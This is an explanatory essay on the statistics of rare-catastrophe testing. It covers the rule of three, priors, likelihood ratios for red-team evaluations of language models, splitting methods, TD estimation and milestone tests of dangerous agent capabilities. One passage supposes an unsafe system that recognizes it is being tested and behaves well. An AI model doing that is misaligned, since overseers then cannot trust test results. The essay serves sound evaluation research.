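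Aviation sets stricter limits. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) consider a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. A system that just meets it fails once every 10¹⁰ hours on average, so testing one copy until it failed would take, on average, over a million years. Testing 10,000 copies in parallel would still take 114 years to produce one failure.

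One shortcut to high reliability, which depends on programs failing independently, is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote. The system then fails only if at least two versions are wrong together. If each version fails once in 10⁵ hours and the failures are independent, two versions fail together about once in 10¹⁰ hours. Butler and Finelli consider a case where the true rate of joint failures is one in 10⁷ hours. A hundred years of testing would probably show none, and an engineer might conclude that the versions are independent. By the rule of three, however, a hundred years without a joint failure only excludes rates above about one in 300,000 hours. The rest of the claimed safety comes from assuming independence, and that assumption has failed where researchers could test it. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million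 inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence predicts.

### What the evaluator believed beforehand

These bounds use only the test data. An evaluator usually knows more, such as how the system was built or how its predecessor behaved, and Bayesian statistics can include that knowledge. The evaluator chooses a prior distribution to describe which values of p are plausible before the test, then updates it with the test result to get a posterior distribution.

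Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, did this for a program that has run for some time without failing. For an observer who starts out in a particular kind of complete ignorance, the chance that the program survives a further time t after running cleanly for a time t₀ is

t₀/(t₀ + t).

An observer who starts with no knowledge of the failure rate should therefore give a system that has not yet failed a 50% chance of lasting as long again. After 1,000 episodes of the fast policy without a catastrophe, this observer should give even odds on another 1,000, although the true chance is 82%. To give even odds on a billion hours without failure, the observer would first have to see a billion hours without failure.

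Stronger prior beliefs shorten the test required, but then most of the confidence comes from the prior. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer who sees a thousand hours without failure can conclude that the median time to failure is a million hours only by more or less believing it from the start. A developer's good record doesn't justify such a strong belief. If all n earlier products met their goals, an observer with no other information should give the next one a chance of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of meeting its own. After ten successes out of ten, the eleventh product still has a one in twelve chance of falling short.

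The prior strongly affects the estimate even when it is meant to be neutral. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) uses beta distributions, a flexible family for an unknown probability. A Beta(*a*, *b*) prior carries roughly as much information as having seen *a* events in *a* + *b* trials. After *n* trials without an event, it becomes Beta(*a*, *b* + *n*), with a mean of *a*/(*a* + *b* + *n*). The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), and the Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), are both standard choices for representing no prior knowledge. Their means are nearly equal after many events but differ by a factor of about two when there are none.

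Because the value of fast is linear in p, its expected value depends only on the posterior mean of p. This is what 1,000 clean episodes imply under four priors:

| Prior for p | Mean of p after the test | Expected value of fast |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1), uniform | 1.0×10⁻³ | −90 |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5), Jeffreys | 5.0×10⁻⁴ | −40 |
| Beta(1, 9,999) | 9.1×10⁻⁵ | +0.9 |
| Beta(0.1, 999.9) | 5.0×10⁻⁵ | +5.0 |

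The last two priors have the same mean, one in 10,000, and differ only in how confident the evaluator is in it. The true value is −10. None of the priors in the table gives an estimate close to that, and the evaluator could not use the test data to choose among them.

If the evaluator uses the same prior for both actions and both pass equally long tests without a catastrophe, their posterior mean catastrophe rates are equal, and fast ranks 2 points ahead of careful whatever the prior was. Careful can rank first only if the evaluator already has some other reason to believe fast is more dangerous, such as the physics of braking distances, and still estimates after the test that fast causes at least one more catastrophe per 50,000 episodes than careful does.

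Winkler and colleagues argue for using such knowledge openly. In their example, taken from Hanley and Lippman-Hand, an older X-ray contrast agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new one has caused none in 167. The rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of 1.8% for the new agent's risk, twelve times the old agent's risk. A uniform prior gives almost the same limit, but it also implies that before the trial the new agent had an even chance of harming more than half of patients. With a prior centred on the old agent's risk, the 95% limit falls to 0.11%.

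They also warn that a cautious bound can mislead when it is used in a further calculation. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The chance that she was ill is about 5% using the posterior mean for the rate of false alarms, but less than 2% using the upper bound, so the seemingly cautious choice would have given her parents less reason to worry.

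Self-driving cars raise the same issue. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 message to a system safety mailing list, a researcher who had reworked Kalra and Paddock's problem points out that developers always take precautions that justify some confidence in a car before its first mile. Even with this prior confidence included, the researcher finds that strong claims are hard to prove, and that confidence after safe driving depends heavily on confidence before it.

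### How much a clean result should move the odds

An evaluator can separate the evidence in the test from the prior by computing the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the system is unsafe divided by its probability if the system is acceptable. Multiplying the prior odds that the system is unsafe by this ratio gives the new odds. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio of 0.5 halves them, which is one bit of evidence that the system is acceptable.

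Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this to safety tests of language models. The work is a July 2026 preprint by a single author at the research arm of a security company, APIsec. Kaur claims no mathematical novelty, and anyone can check the algebra by hand. If harmful outputs have a rate of p₁ under the unsafe hypothesis and p₀ under the acceptable one, the likelihood ratio of n clean trials is

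[(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)]ⁿ.

Kaur's main example uses 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. The unsafe rate is one harmful output in 1,000, and the acceptable rate is half that. If no prompt produces a harmful output, the likelihood ratio of unsafe to acceptable is 0.77, which is 0.375 bits of evidence that the model is acceptable. An evaluator who started at 50% would lower the probability that the model is unsafe to about 44%. A single harmful output among the 520 would instead give 0.625 bits of evidence that the model is unsafe.

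A test of this size is much more informative about more common harms. If the two possible rates are 1% and 0.5%, 458 clean prompts cut the odds of the higher rate tenfold. Kaur concludes that existing test sets are adequate for harms that occur at a rate of around 1% but far too small for rare ones, and calls the view that they are worthless an overcorrection.

Kaur also claims that, again for 520 prompts, a clean result outweighs a single observed harm once the unsafe rate is above about 0.13%. The arithmetic is correct, but the claim is easy to misread. Above about 0.27%, one harm in 520 prompts is also evidence that the model is acceptable, because the unsafe hypothesis predicts more harms. At 1%, a clean result carries 1.4 times the evidence of one harm, and both results favour the acceptable hypothesis.

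The comparison also depends on how far apart the hypotheses are. In the running example, suppose the unsafe rate is that of fast and the acceptable rate is that of careful, which is 20 times lower. A thousand clean episodes then give 0.27 bits of evidence for the acceptable rate, while a single catastrophe among them gives about 4 bits for the unsafe rate. Cutting the odds of the unsafe rate tenfold takes about 12,100 clean episodes.

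The preprint's central result is a boundary below which clean tests stop being useful. If the largest affordable test has N trials, the acceptable rate is half the unsafe one, and a clean result has to at least halve the odds, the unsafe rate must be at least

2 · ln 2/N.

For N = 100,000 this is about 1.4×10⁻⁵, a little above careful's rate of 10⁻⁵. For rates below the boundary, Kaur advises developers to stop asking for bigger tests and look for other kinds of evidence.

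This boundary depends on the standard of evidence and the number of trials. Halving the odds is a weak standard. For someone who starts at even odds and considers releasing an unsafe system 100 times as bad as a needless delay, a clean result has to cut the odds a hundredfold, which raises the boundary to about 9×10⁻⁵. The limit of 100,000 trials is an assumption about budgets. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) regenerated answers to about 100,000 real conversations with each of five OpenAI models, so tests of this size are already practical. They use the rule of three in reverse to calculate that a failure with a true rate of 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in that many samples.

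### Clean results from a red team

A red team that finds nothing may provide far more evidence than a random test that finds nothing, or it may provide none. Kaur uses the same formula for both but, for a red team, replaces the two harm rates with q₁, the chance that the procedure produces a harmful result from an unsafe system, and q₀, the chance that it does so from an acceptable one.

| q₁ (unsafe system) | q₀ (acceptable system) | Evidence from one clean campaign |
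|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 3.17 bits |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.58 bits |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 bits |

In the top row, a clean campaign cuts the odds that the system is unsafe by a factor of nine. A random test with Kaur's rates of one in 1,000 and one in 2,000 would need about 4,400 clean prompts to do the same. In the bottom row, the testers break safe and unsafe systems equally often, so failing to break this one doesn't change the odds. All three procedures have the same success rate against unsafe systems, so the attack success rate (the share of attempts that succeed) isn't enough to determine how much a clean result lowers the odds.

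These rates are illustrations, and Kaur has not measured them for any real red team. (A caption in the preprint describes the gap between the procedures with q₀ of 0.1 and 0.85 as two orders of magnitude, but by Kaur's formula it is a factor of about five per campaign.) Measuring q₁ requires a positive control, which is a system known to be unsafe that testers can try their methods on. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such systems but almost never publish how often their testers succeed against them. Measuring q₀ is harder because it requires a system already known to be acceptable. However, an upper limit on q₀ is enough, since it gives a lower limit on the strength of the evidence.

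The positive control can also overstate the testers' ability to find faults in the real target. If they succeed against the control 90% of the time but would succeed against the real target only half the time, because the target hides its faults better, a clean campaign provides 0.85 bits of evidence instead of 3.17.

Even a well-measured campaign tests a different claim from the rule of three. For the car, it might cut the odds of a braking defect by a factor of nine, but q₁ and q₀ do not measure how often that defect would cause a crash in deployment.

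### Independent trials and a fixed scoring rule

Every calculation so far counts independent trials. An expert who sends a model 100 messages, each based on the last reply, has run one campaign, which counts as one trial. Kaur calls counting it as 100 trials the most likely misuse of the framework.

Fixed test sets have a milder form of the problem because many of their prompts are variations on a few templates. Suppose 1,000 episodes of fast consist of 100 road scenarios repeated ten times each, and the scenario alone determines whether the car crashes. The test then has only 100 independent trials, so the bound on p rises from 0.3% to 3%, and the lowest value of fast consistent with the results drops from −290 to about −2,990.

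For weaker dependence, Kaur uses the design effect, a standard correction from survey statistics that divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each group and ρ is the correlation within a group. For groups of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so each group counts as about seven independent prompts. Kaur calls this a rough approximation and prefers a beta-binomial model, in which the harm rate varies from group to group. Under that model, when harms are rare, a group of 25 with no harm counts as about 12 independent prompts.

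Some kinds of dependence between episodes limit the evidence a test can provide, however many episodes it includes. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an unsafe system recognizes the test and behaves well throughout. An unsafe system then has at least a 20% chance of producing a clean result, so the likelihood ratio of unsafe to safe is at least 0.2. A clean result therefore provides at most 2.3 bits of evidence that the system is safe.

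The scoring rule defines which events the test counts. If an automated judge misses half of all catastrophes, a clean record bounds only the rate of those it would catch. After 1,000 clean episodes of fast, the bound on p therefore doubles to 0.6%, and the lowest value consistent with that bound becomes −590.

An evaluator could also count near misses. Kaur describes more sensitive detection as the only way to move a harm above the boundary, since it raises the rate of the counted event. But a test with no near misses or catastrophes still bounds the catastrophe rate at 3/n, unless the evaluator also knows how often a near miss turns into a catastrophe. If one in 100 does, 1,000 episodes without a near miss bound p at 3×10⁻⁵, which puts the value of fast at +7 or higher. Fast would almost never pass that test, because at its true catastrophe rate it would have a near miss in one episode out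 of 50, or about 20 in 1,000 episodes.

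## Estimating a rare catastrophe through its earlier steps

An evaluator can estimate the rate of catastrophes by multiplying the rate of near misses by the fraction that turn into catastrophes. If both estimates are good, the product can be accurate even if no test episode has run from an ordinary start to a crash. Temporal-difference learning, multilevel splitting and subset simulation all build on this idea, and all need some knowledge of the intermediate steps.

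### Four warning stages

Suppose a crash takes four steps. An obstacle appears in the car's path, the car detects it late, the brakes fail to stop the car in time, and the car fails to steer around the obstacle. Each step has a probability of 0.1 once the previous one has happened, so p is 0.1⁴, or 10⁻⁴.

A test of 1,000 full episodes has an expected 0.1 crashes, and the relative error of the plain average is about 316%. About nine in ten such tests contain no crash and give an estimate of zero.

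Now suppose the evaluator has a simulator that can start an episode at any of the four stages. The same 1,000 starts become 250 from each stage, and each run lasts only until the car passes to the next stage or gets out of danger. About 25 runs pass at every stage. The squared relative error for one stage is 0.9/(250 × 0.1) = 0.036. The four estimates are independent, so the squared relative error of their product is

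(1 + 0.036)⁴ − 1 = 0.152,

which gives a relative error of about 39%. The plain average would need about 66,000 full episodes to do as well.

The number of stages matters too. The next table varies it while keeping p at 10⁻⁴ and the total at 1,000 starts.

| Stages | Chance of passing each | Starts per stage | Relative error of p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 1,000 | 316% |
| 2 | 0.01 | 500 | 66% |
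| 4 | 0.1 | 250 | 39% |
| 8 | 0.32 | 125 | 38% |
| 20 | 0.63 | 50 | 51% |

With two stages, passing either one is still fairly rare. With 20, each stage gets too few starts, and the small errors add up.

The advantage grows as the catastrophe gets rarer. If p were 10⁻⁸, with eight stages of probability 0.1, reaching a relative error of 39% would take about 4,000 staged starts, compared with 660 million full episodes. Reducing p from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁸ makes the staged test four times as long and the plain test 10,000 times as long.

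All these figures depend on the assumption that a run started at stage three behaves like an episode that reached stage three on its own. Testing each stage separately cannot confirm this.

### The Bellman equation and the transition table

Temporal-difference learning applies the same idea to any number of states, connected in any way. Let V(s) be the expected return from state s under the policy. After one step, the agent has received a reward R and is in a new state s′, so

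V(s) = E[ R + γ · V(s′) ].

This is the Bellman equation. If the number of states is finite, each state has one such equation, and together they form a linear system. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) writes the system as (I − γP)V = r, where P is the table of transition probabilities under the policy, r lists the expected rewards and I is the identity matrix. Anyone who knows P and r can solve for V, the values of all the states, without running an episode.

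If the only reward is 1 for a crash, the last stage in the four-stage example has a value of 0.1. The third stage leads to the last with probability 0.1, so its value is 0.01. By the same calculation, the second stage has a value of 0.001 and the first has a value of 0.0001.

The simplest form of temporal-difference learning changes one value after every observed step:

new V(s) = V(s) + η · (R + γ · V(s′) − V(s)),

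where η, the learning rate, is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the estimate for the last stage is already 0.1 and the estimate for the one before it is zero. If an episode passes from the one to the other, a learning rate of 0.01 raises the earlier estimate to 0.001. The car may then steer clear of the obstacle, but the estimate has already gone up because the car entered a dangerous state.

The least-squares version uses all the data at once. In a problem with a finite number of states, it amounts to estimating the transition table and then solving:

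1. For every state, count how often the next step led to each other state.
2. Divide by the number of visits to get an estimated table, and average the rewards in the same way.
3. Put the estimated table and rewards into the Bellman equations and solve them for V.

Multiplying the estimated probabilities of each stage is no better than taking the plain average if every episode starts at the beginning and only one path leads to the crash. Suppose that, of 1,000 full episodes, 97 pass the first stage, 11 the second, one the third and none the fourth. The estimate is 97/1,000 × 11/97 × 1/11 × 0/1, which is zero, the same as the plain average. The method helps when some episodes start in later states, or when different paths lead to the same state.

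The choice between fast and careful shows how shared states help. Suppose again that 1% of near misses end in a crash, this time regardless of which action led to them. Fast then leads to a near miss in 2% of visits and careful in 0.1%. An evaluator takes each action 1,000 times and then runs another 1,000 episodes that start from a near miss. On average, there are 20 near misses after fast, one after careful, and ten crashes in the last 1,000 episodes.

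The relative error of p is then about 39% for fast, or 8 points of value. For careful it is about 110%, but that is only about 1 point. Careful ranks above fast more than 99.9% of the time. With the plain average, it took 20,000 visits to each action to get this ranking 97% of the time.

Pooling near misses from both actions is valid only if they are equally dangerous. If near misses after fast happen at higher speed, "near miss" isn't a proper state because it leaves out the speed, and pooling makes fast look safer than it is.

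### Why errors in the table need not grow

Cheng and Weare compare the least-squares estimator with the plain average as the number of states, n, grows and the event becomes rarer. For a state with a small value u, the plain average often needs roughly 1/u episodes, and these can be extremely long because each must run to its end. The least-squares estimator can use fragments of a fixed length τ, even single steps.

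Small errors in the transition table might become large ones when the evaluator solves the equations. Standard theory for linear systems gives a worst-case factor by which errors can grow, and in the rare-event problems Cheng and Weare study, this factor increases with the expected time until the episode ends. On that basis, simulating fragments instead of full episodes would have no advantage, even though each fragment takes less compute.

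Cheng and Weare show that this worst case is far too pessimistic here, because the error in a transition frequency depends on how common the transition is. If a step has a probability of one in a million, the variance of its estimated frequency is also tiny, so the table's errors are small where they would most affect the final estimate.

The test problem is a chain of n states. At every step the process stays where it is or moves to a neighbouring state. The transition probabilities pull it towards the two ends and the middle, and the time it takes to escape from any of these three areas grows exponentially with n. Yet no single step is rare, because from every inner state the process has at least a 13% chance of moving to each neighbour.

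Cheng and Weare estimated the average time until the process reaches either end and the chance that it reaches the right end before the left. They used chains of 20, 40 and 80 states, drew starting states evenly from the inner states, and observed one step from each. For the same amount of data, the squared relative error grew more slowly than n³ for the least-squares estimates and exponentially for the plain average.

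With 80 states, their formula gives a chance of about 3×10⁻⁷ of reaching the right end before the left when starting from the state next to the left end. The plain average needs about 900 million episodes from that state to estimate this chance with a relative error of 6%. The least-squares estimator is about as accurate with 5.12 million single steps, the sample size they used for this chain, which works out to about 66,000 steps from each inner state.

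Their theorem extends this pattern to other problems. The squared relative error, multiplied by the number of samples, stays below a constant times n³ (and times τ, if rewards can also arrive before the end). The theorem applies only to large samples, though their simulations agreed with it at the sizes they tried. It requires a finite number of states and a Markov process, in which the current state determines the probabilities of everything that follows. Each state's share of the starts must be at least some fixed fraction of 1/n. There must also be a path from each non-terminal state to every other state through steps whose probability is at least c, where c does not shrink as n grows, and long direct jumps must be very improbable.

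The constant in the theorem depends heavily on c. It contains the factor e^((ln c)²/β), where β measures how quickly the probability of a jump falls with its length. With β = 1, this factor is about 200 for c = 0.1 and about 1.6 billion for c = 0.01. The theorem therefore guarantees little when a path to the catastrophe includes one very improbable step. The true error can still be far below the bound, and a step of probability 0.01 did no harm in the near-miss example.

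The requirement on starting states is probably the hardest to meet outside a simulator. When Cheng and Weare sampled starting states in proportion to how often the process visits them in the long run, the error of the least-squares estimator grew exponentially too. With 80 states, the sample usually missed so many states that the equations had no solution. Ordinary driving logs have the same problem, because they contain millions of records of quiet roads and hardly any of the last second before a crash.

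Even with good starts, the best fragments are sometimes longer than a single step. In a slower chain of 40 states, where the process usually stays put, the error was smallest at a τ of about 30 steps. In very short fragments, mostly nothing happens, while with very long ones the method becomes the plain average again. Cheng and Weare also warn that the step-by-step form of temporal-difference learning converges very slowly when the event takes a long time to occur, so their result is not a guarantee for every method of this family.

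### Multilevel splitting and subset simulation

A realistic driving simulator has too many states for a table. Multilevel splitting instead uses a score that measures how close an episode has come to a catastrophe. *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm* (2015) traces the method to Kahn and Harris in 1951. That makes it about as old as importance sampling, which draws dangerous situations more often and corrects for this with weights.

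For the car, the score might be based on the smallest gap between it and anything it could hit. With 250 episodes per level, a common version works like this:

1. Run 250 episodes from the ordinary start and record the highest danger score of each.
2. Set the first threshold so that the 25 most dangerous episodes exceed it.
3. Discard the other 225. Copy the survivors, each from the moment it crossed the threshold, until there are 250 again, and let every copy continue with fresh random events.
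4. Set the next threshold in the same way and repeat, until at least 25 episodes end in a catastrophe.
5. Multiply the shares that survived at each level.

If a tenth of the episodes survive at each of three thresholds and 30 of the last 250 episodes crash, the estimate is 0.1³ × 0.12, or 1.2×10⁻⁴. Unlike tests at prepared stages, the copies in step 3 start from points that earlier episodes actually reached, so the evaluator does not have to guess what a typical near miss looks like.

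Subset simulation follows the same plan for systems that have no intermediate moment from which to restart a simulation. Siu-Kui Au and James Beck developed it to study tall buildings and bridges in earthquakes (Zuev, 2015, *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation*). A model of the building takes a long list of random inputs, such as loads and material properties, and calculates a response, such as how far the roof moves. The first level is a plain random sample of these lists. With 250 sampled lists and a survival rate of 0.1, the threshold lies midway between the 25th and 26th largest responses.

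A Markov chain generates the new inputs for the next level. The program takes an input whose response is above the threshold and proposes a small random change to each of its numbers. It accepts or rejects each change according to how probable the new number is compared with the old one, then checks the response to the altered input. If the response is still above the threshold, the program adds the altered input to the sample. Otherwise, it counts the old input again. After many steps, the sample represents all inputs whose responses are above the threshold, in proportion to their probability.

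Choosing the thresholds involves a compromise, as choosing the number of stages did. According to *Approximate Bayesian Computation by Subset Simulation* (2014), wide spacing brings back the rare-event problem, while narrow spacing requires many levels. *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* (2026) fixes the survival rate at each level at a value between 0.1 and 0.3, close to the rates in the best rows of the table above.

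Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) estimate in *SCARCE* that subset simulation needs roughly 100,000 samples for a probability of 10⁻⁵, while a plain average needs 10 million for a relative error of 10%. The policy careful has this catastrophe probability.

For that accuracy, 22,500 independent samples would be enough, but samples at the later levels are not independent, because many descend from the same few survivors and resemble one another. *Bayesian Post-Processor and other Enhancements of Subset Simulation for Estimating Failure Probabilities* (2011) reports that the original form of the Markov chain method produces very highly correlated samples when there are many inputs, which is why subset simulation uses a modified form. In the four-stage example, if the 250 samples at each of the last three stages are only as informative as 50 independent ones, the relative error rises from 39%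 to 84%.

The product from multilevel splitting is unbiased if the thresholds are fixed in advance. Choosing them from the sample is more convenient but can introduce a bias. Wang and colleagues put this bias on the order of 1/N for N samples per level, so it is usually a smaller problem than the correlation.

The method also works outside engineering. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applies it to the internal activations of small language models.

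### Crashes without warning and misleading scores

Splitting a probability into stages helps only with catastrophes that go through those stages. Suppose the car crashes through the four-stage path with probability 10⁻⁴ per episode, and through a software fault that locks the steering without warning, also with probability 10⁻⁴. The true p is then 2×10⁻⁴, the same as for fast.

A test with 1,000 staged starts has at most about a 10% chance of including a steering fault. Without one, the test gives an estimate of p near 10⁻⁴ with a relative error of about 39%, and nothing in the data indicates that half of the danger is missing. The value of fast then appears to be about zero, when it is really −10. The rule of three still applies to the sudden fault, so 1,000 starts without one would show only that its rate is probably below 0.3%, and adding stages to the other path can't lower that limit.

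A badly chosen score can miss a catastrophe that has warning signs. For example, a car about to drive off a bridge may be far from all other road users. If the score measures only the distance to them, the algorithm discards this episode at the first threshold and uses the rest of its computation to simulate heavy traffic.

Wang and colleagues regard the handcrafted score as the main weakness of ordinary subset simulation. They require the share of true failures to rise with every threshold, so that a higher score means more danger. They tested their approach by estimating how often small disturbances to an image make a classifier misread a handwritten digit. Ordinary subset simulation consistently overestimated this rate, even with tuned settings. A score learned from labelled examples of failures and normal cases reduced the average error by a factor of 400 to 500. Learning the score requires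 examples of failures, which are easy to collect for digits but scarce for real catastrophes.

An imperfect score is still usable if its errors are known. Let A be the event that the score exceeds some level, and T a true catastrophe. Precision is the share of A events that are catastrophes, and recall is the share of catastrophes that are A events. Bayes' rule then gives

P(T) = P(A) · precision/recall.

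If a gap of less than half a metre occurs in one episode out of 1,000, 8% of those episodes are crashes, and 80% of all crashes involve such a gap, then the crash probability p is 0.001 × 0.08/0.8, or 10⁻⁴. The 8% (precision) is fairly easy to measure, because the simulator can produce as many episodes with such a gap as needed. The 80% (recall) is difficult to measure, because it requires a representative sample of crashes, including those without such a gap, and crashes are rare.

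### Conditions that the stages do not record

Suppose that one trip in 100 is on black ice, which the evaluator does not record. On ice, the car passes each of the four stages with probability 0.5. On a dry road the probability is 0.096, so the average over all trips is still 0.1 at each stage.

An evaluator who starts 250 runs from each prepared stage, with ice in 1% of them, finds 0.1 four times and multiplies to 10⁻⁴. The true probability is

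0.01 × 0.5⁴ + 0.99 × 0.096⁴ ≈ 7.1×10⁻⁴,

about seven times as high. Ice is present on 1% of trips but in 88% of crashes, because every stage passed makes it more likely that the road is icy. The prepared starts remove this link between the stages. More runs would not help, since each of the four estimates is correct on its own terms.

A limited number of full episodes can reveal the error before any crash occurs. In 10,000 ordinary episodes, about 21 pass the first three stages, but the product of the stage estimates implies only about ten.

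Multilevel splitting handles the ice better because its copies inherit the simulator's whole state, including variables left out of the score. It still depends on luck at the first level, where there is an 8% chance that none of the first 250 episodes is icy. The estimate is then typically about an eighth of the true probability. Making ice part of the state and including enough icy starts fixes the least-squares estimator, but the evaluator has to know that ice matters.

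The same problem affects tests of whether an AI agent could complete a dangerous task with several steps. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues proposed dividing such tasks into milestones and starting the agent from a prepared state at each one. In one of their tests, two Gemini models failed all ten runs at each of four milestones. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues calculate what such a series of failures can prove.

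If forty complete runs all fail, the upper bound on p is 8.8% at 97.5% confidence. If the forty failures are instead split evenly across four milestones, and the chances multiply, the bound is 8.8% to the fourth power, or about 6×10⁻⁵. Under this bound, an agent making 166 complete attempts would have less than a 1% chance of ever succeeding. Both tests consist of forty failures, so the assumptions alone make the second bound more than 1,000 times lower.

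Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues state these assumptions explicitly. The agent must not skip a milestone or find another route. Its chance of passing a milestone in deployment must also be no higher than in the test, whatever has happened before. They call this second condition the transport assumption, and the test does not check it. A shared hidden cause is enough to violate it. If every step succeeds exactly when a hidden condition holds, and the condition holds in a fraction r of campaigns, each milestone passes with probability r. For two milestones the product is r², but the true chance of completing both is r. For four milestones and an r of 0.1, the product would be 1,000 times too low.

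The limit also depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. The same forty clean runs support a limit of 169 single-milestone attempts at a risk below 1% if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but only 10 if it keeps its progress.

There is some evidence that milestone estimates are too low in practice. In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) studied the milestone method as a Monte Carlo estimator and found that it reduces variance but underestimates the true success rate for many real-world tasks. They attribute the underestimation to the method's restrictive assumptions.

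### Approximation that smooths the danger away

When there are too many states to list in a table, temporal-difference learning usually represents values by a formula with adjustable parameters, such as a weighted sum of features or a neural network. States with similar features then receive similar values. This lets the agent generalize to states it has never visited, but it is risky when one rare state is much more dangerous than others with similar features.

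In the four-stage example, the true crash probabilities at the four stages are 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. Suppose the formula is a straight line in the number of stages already passed, fitted to these true values by least squares, with each stage weighted by how often ordinary episodes visit it. The fitted value for the last stage is 0.012, about an eighth of the true value. For the first stage it is about −0.0001, a negative probability. These errors would remain with unlimited data, because the line is already fitted to the true values. They are also hard to detect from the total squared error, the usual measure of fit, which is small because episodes so rarely reach the last stage.

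Estimates can also become less accurate when later outcomes receive more weight. *Stability and Sensitivity Analysis of Relative Temporal-Difference Learning* (2026) shows that, with linear approximation, the bias and variance of a standard temporal-difference method may have no single upper bound across all discount factors below 1. This can matter for catastrophes that occur late in an episode, because they call for a discount factor close to 1.

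A formula that fits the values well can still lead to a poor choice. Weaver and Baxter (1999), in *Reinforcement Learning From State and Temporal Differences*, constructed systems of two and three states in which temporal-difference learning with approximation starts from the best policy and settles on a worse one. This happens because the method reduces the error in the values, but the policy depends on their order. Similarly, if the formula gives near misses the same value as ordinary driving, the estimated danger is equal after fast and careful, and fast ranks 2 points ahead.

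## What red-team episodes change in the average

Every estimate so far has used episodes that unfold as they would in deployment, or a simulator that imitates deployment. Red-team testers deliberately make episodes differ from deployment, and what they change determines whether the average still estimates Q(s,a).

The probability of an episode is a product. It begins with the probability of the starting state. Each step then adds the policy's probability of choosing the action and the environment's probability of responding with a particular reward and next state:

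P(episode) = P(s₀) · π(a₀|s₀) · P(r₁,s₁|s₀,a₀) · π(a₁|s₁) · P(r₂,s₂|s₁,a₁) · ...

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s. Testers can change any of these factors, or something missing from the formula because the recorded state doesn't include it, such as a user's intentions.

| What the testers change | Example with the self-driving car | What the average for a pair (s,a) converges to |
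|---|---|---|
| Only the starting situation | More trips start at dusk on a wet road | The deployment value, Q(s,a) |
| Events after the action | A tester moves a dummy into the car's path each time it swerves | The value against a tester who reacts |
| The policy | The car runs without its emergency brake | The value of a different policy |
| Something the recorded state omits | Pedestrians step out on purpose, and the log does not mention it | A mixture of values in the testers' proportions |

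Suppose the testers change only how trips start. Once the agent is in state s and has taken action a, the probability of the starting state has no effect on what follows, so each return in the list for (s,a) comes from the same distribution as in deployment. Only the lengths of the lists change. The average over all visits is

overall average = Σ w(s,a) · Q(s,a),

where w(s,a) is the share of visits that go to the pair. Testers shift the weights w towards dangerous pairs and leave every Q(s,a) as it was. This can even improve the estimates, since Cheng and Weare's least-squares method failed when dangerous states received too few starts.

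### A hostile user in one episode out of 1,000

The choice between fast and careful shows what happens when the log is incomplete. Suppose one in 1,000 deployment episodes has a hostile user, who tries to make the agent fail. Fast ends in a catastrophe in 20% of these episodes and in no others, so p is 0.001 × 0.2 = 2×10⁻⁴, as before. Careful also fails only with hostile users, in 1% of their episodes. A red team then tests the same policy with hostile users in half of the episodes.

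| Action | Hostile user | Ordinary user | Deployment average | Red-team average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fast | −19,992 | +10 | −10 | −9,991 |
| careful | −992 | +8 | +7 | −492 |

If the log records whether each user was hostile, an evaluator can average the returns of fast separately for hostile and other users. These averages converge to −19,992 for hostile users and +10 for the rest under both the red-team and deployment distributions, because the red team changed only how often each kind of user appears. An evaluator who knows the deployment share of hostile users can recover the deployment value as 0.001 × (−19,992) + 0.999 × 10, or about −10. Importance sampling extends this correction to whole episodes.

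Without that entry in the log, all the returns go into one list, and their average converges to −9,991. After 1,000 red-team visits to fast, the 95% interval runs from about −11,850 to −8,130. This is a good interval for the value under red-team conditions, but the deployment value lies more than eight standard errors above its upper end.

Both columns of averages put careful first, but the red team's ranking would be the same if only one deployment episode in 100,000 had a hostile user. Fast would then be the better choice, worth about +9.8, compared with about +8.0 for careful. Careful is better only if the hostile share is above about one in 9,500. The red-team data can't be used to estimate the real share, because the testers set their own.

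Recording more of what users do only partly helps. Suppose hostile users are ten times as likely as ordinary users to open with a certain question, and the log contains the question but not the intent. In deployment, about 1% of the people who ask it are hostile, and the average value of fast after it is about −188. In the red-team data, 91% of the people who ask the same question are hostile, and the average is about −18,170.

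Even a column for hostility may be too coarse. If professional testers know attacks that few hostile users know, their 20% would be too high an estimate for deployment, and the record would need to include skill as well as intent.

### Testers who react to the agent

In the example, a hostile user gets one chance per episode. A tester who watches the agent may try again if the first attempt fails. With three independent chances at 20% each, the probability of a catastrophe is 1 − 0.8³, or 48.8%, and the average for fast with a hostile user falls from −19,992 to about −48,800. A column for hostility does not account for this difference, because the state is the same when the agent chooses fast but the events after the choice have different probabilities.

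Tests of language models often use attackers that adapt. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model's safety document, describes automated attackers that read the model's answers and adjust their strategy over several turns. The results estimate how the model fares against such attackers, and they apply to deployment to the extent that real attackers are equally persistent.

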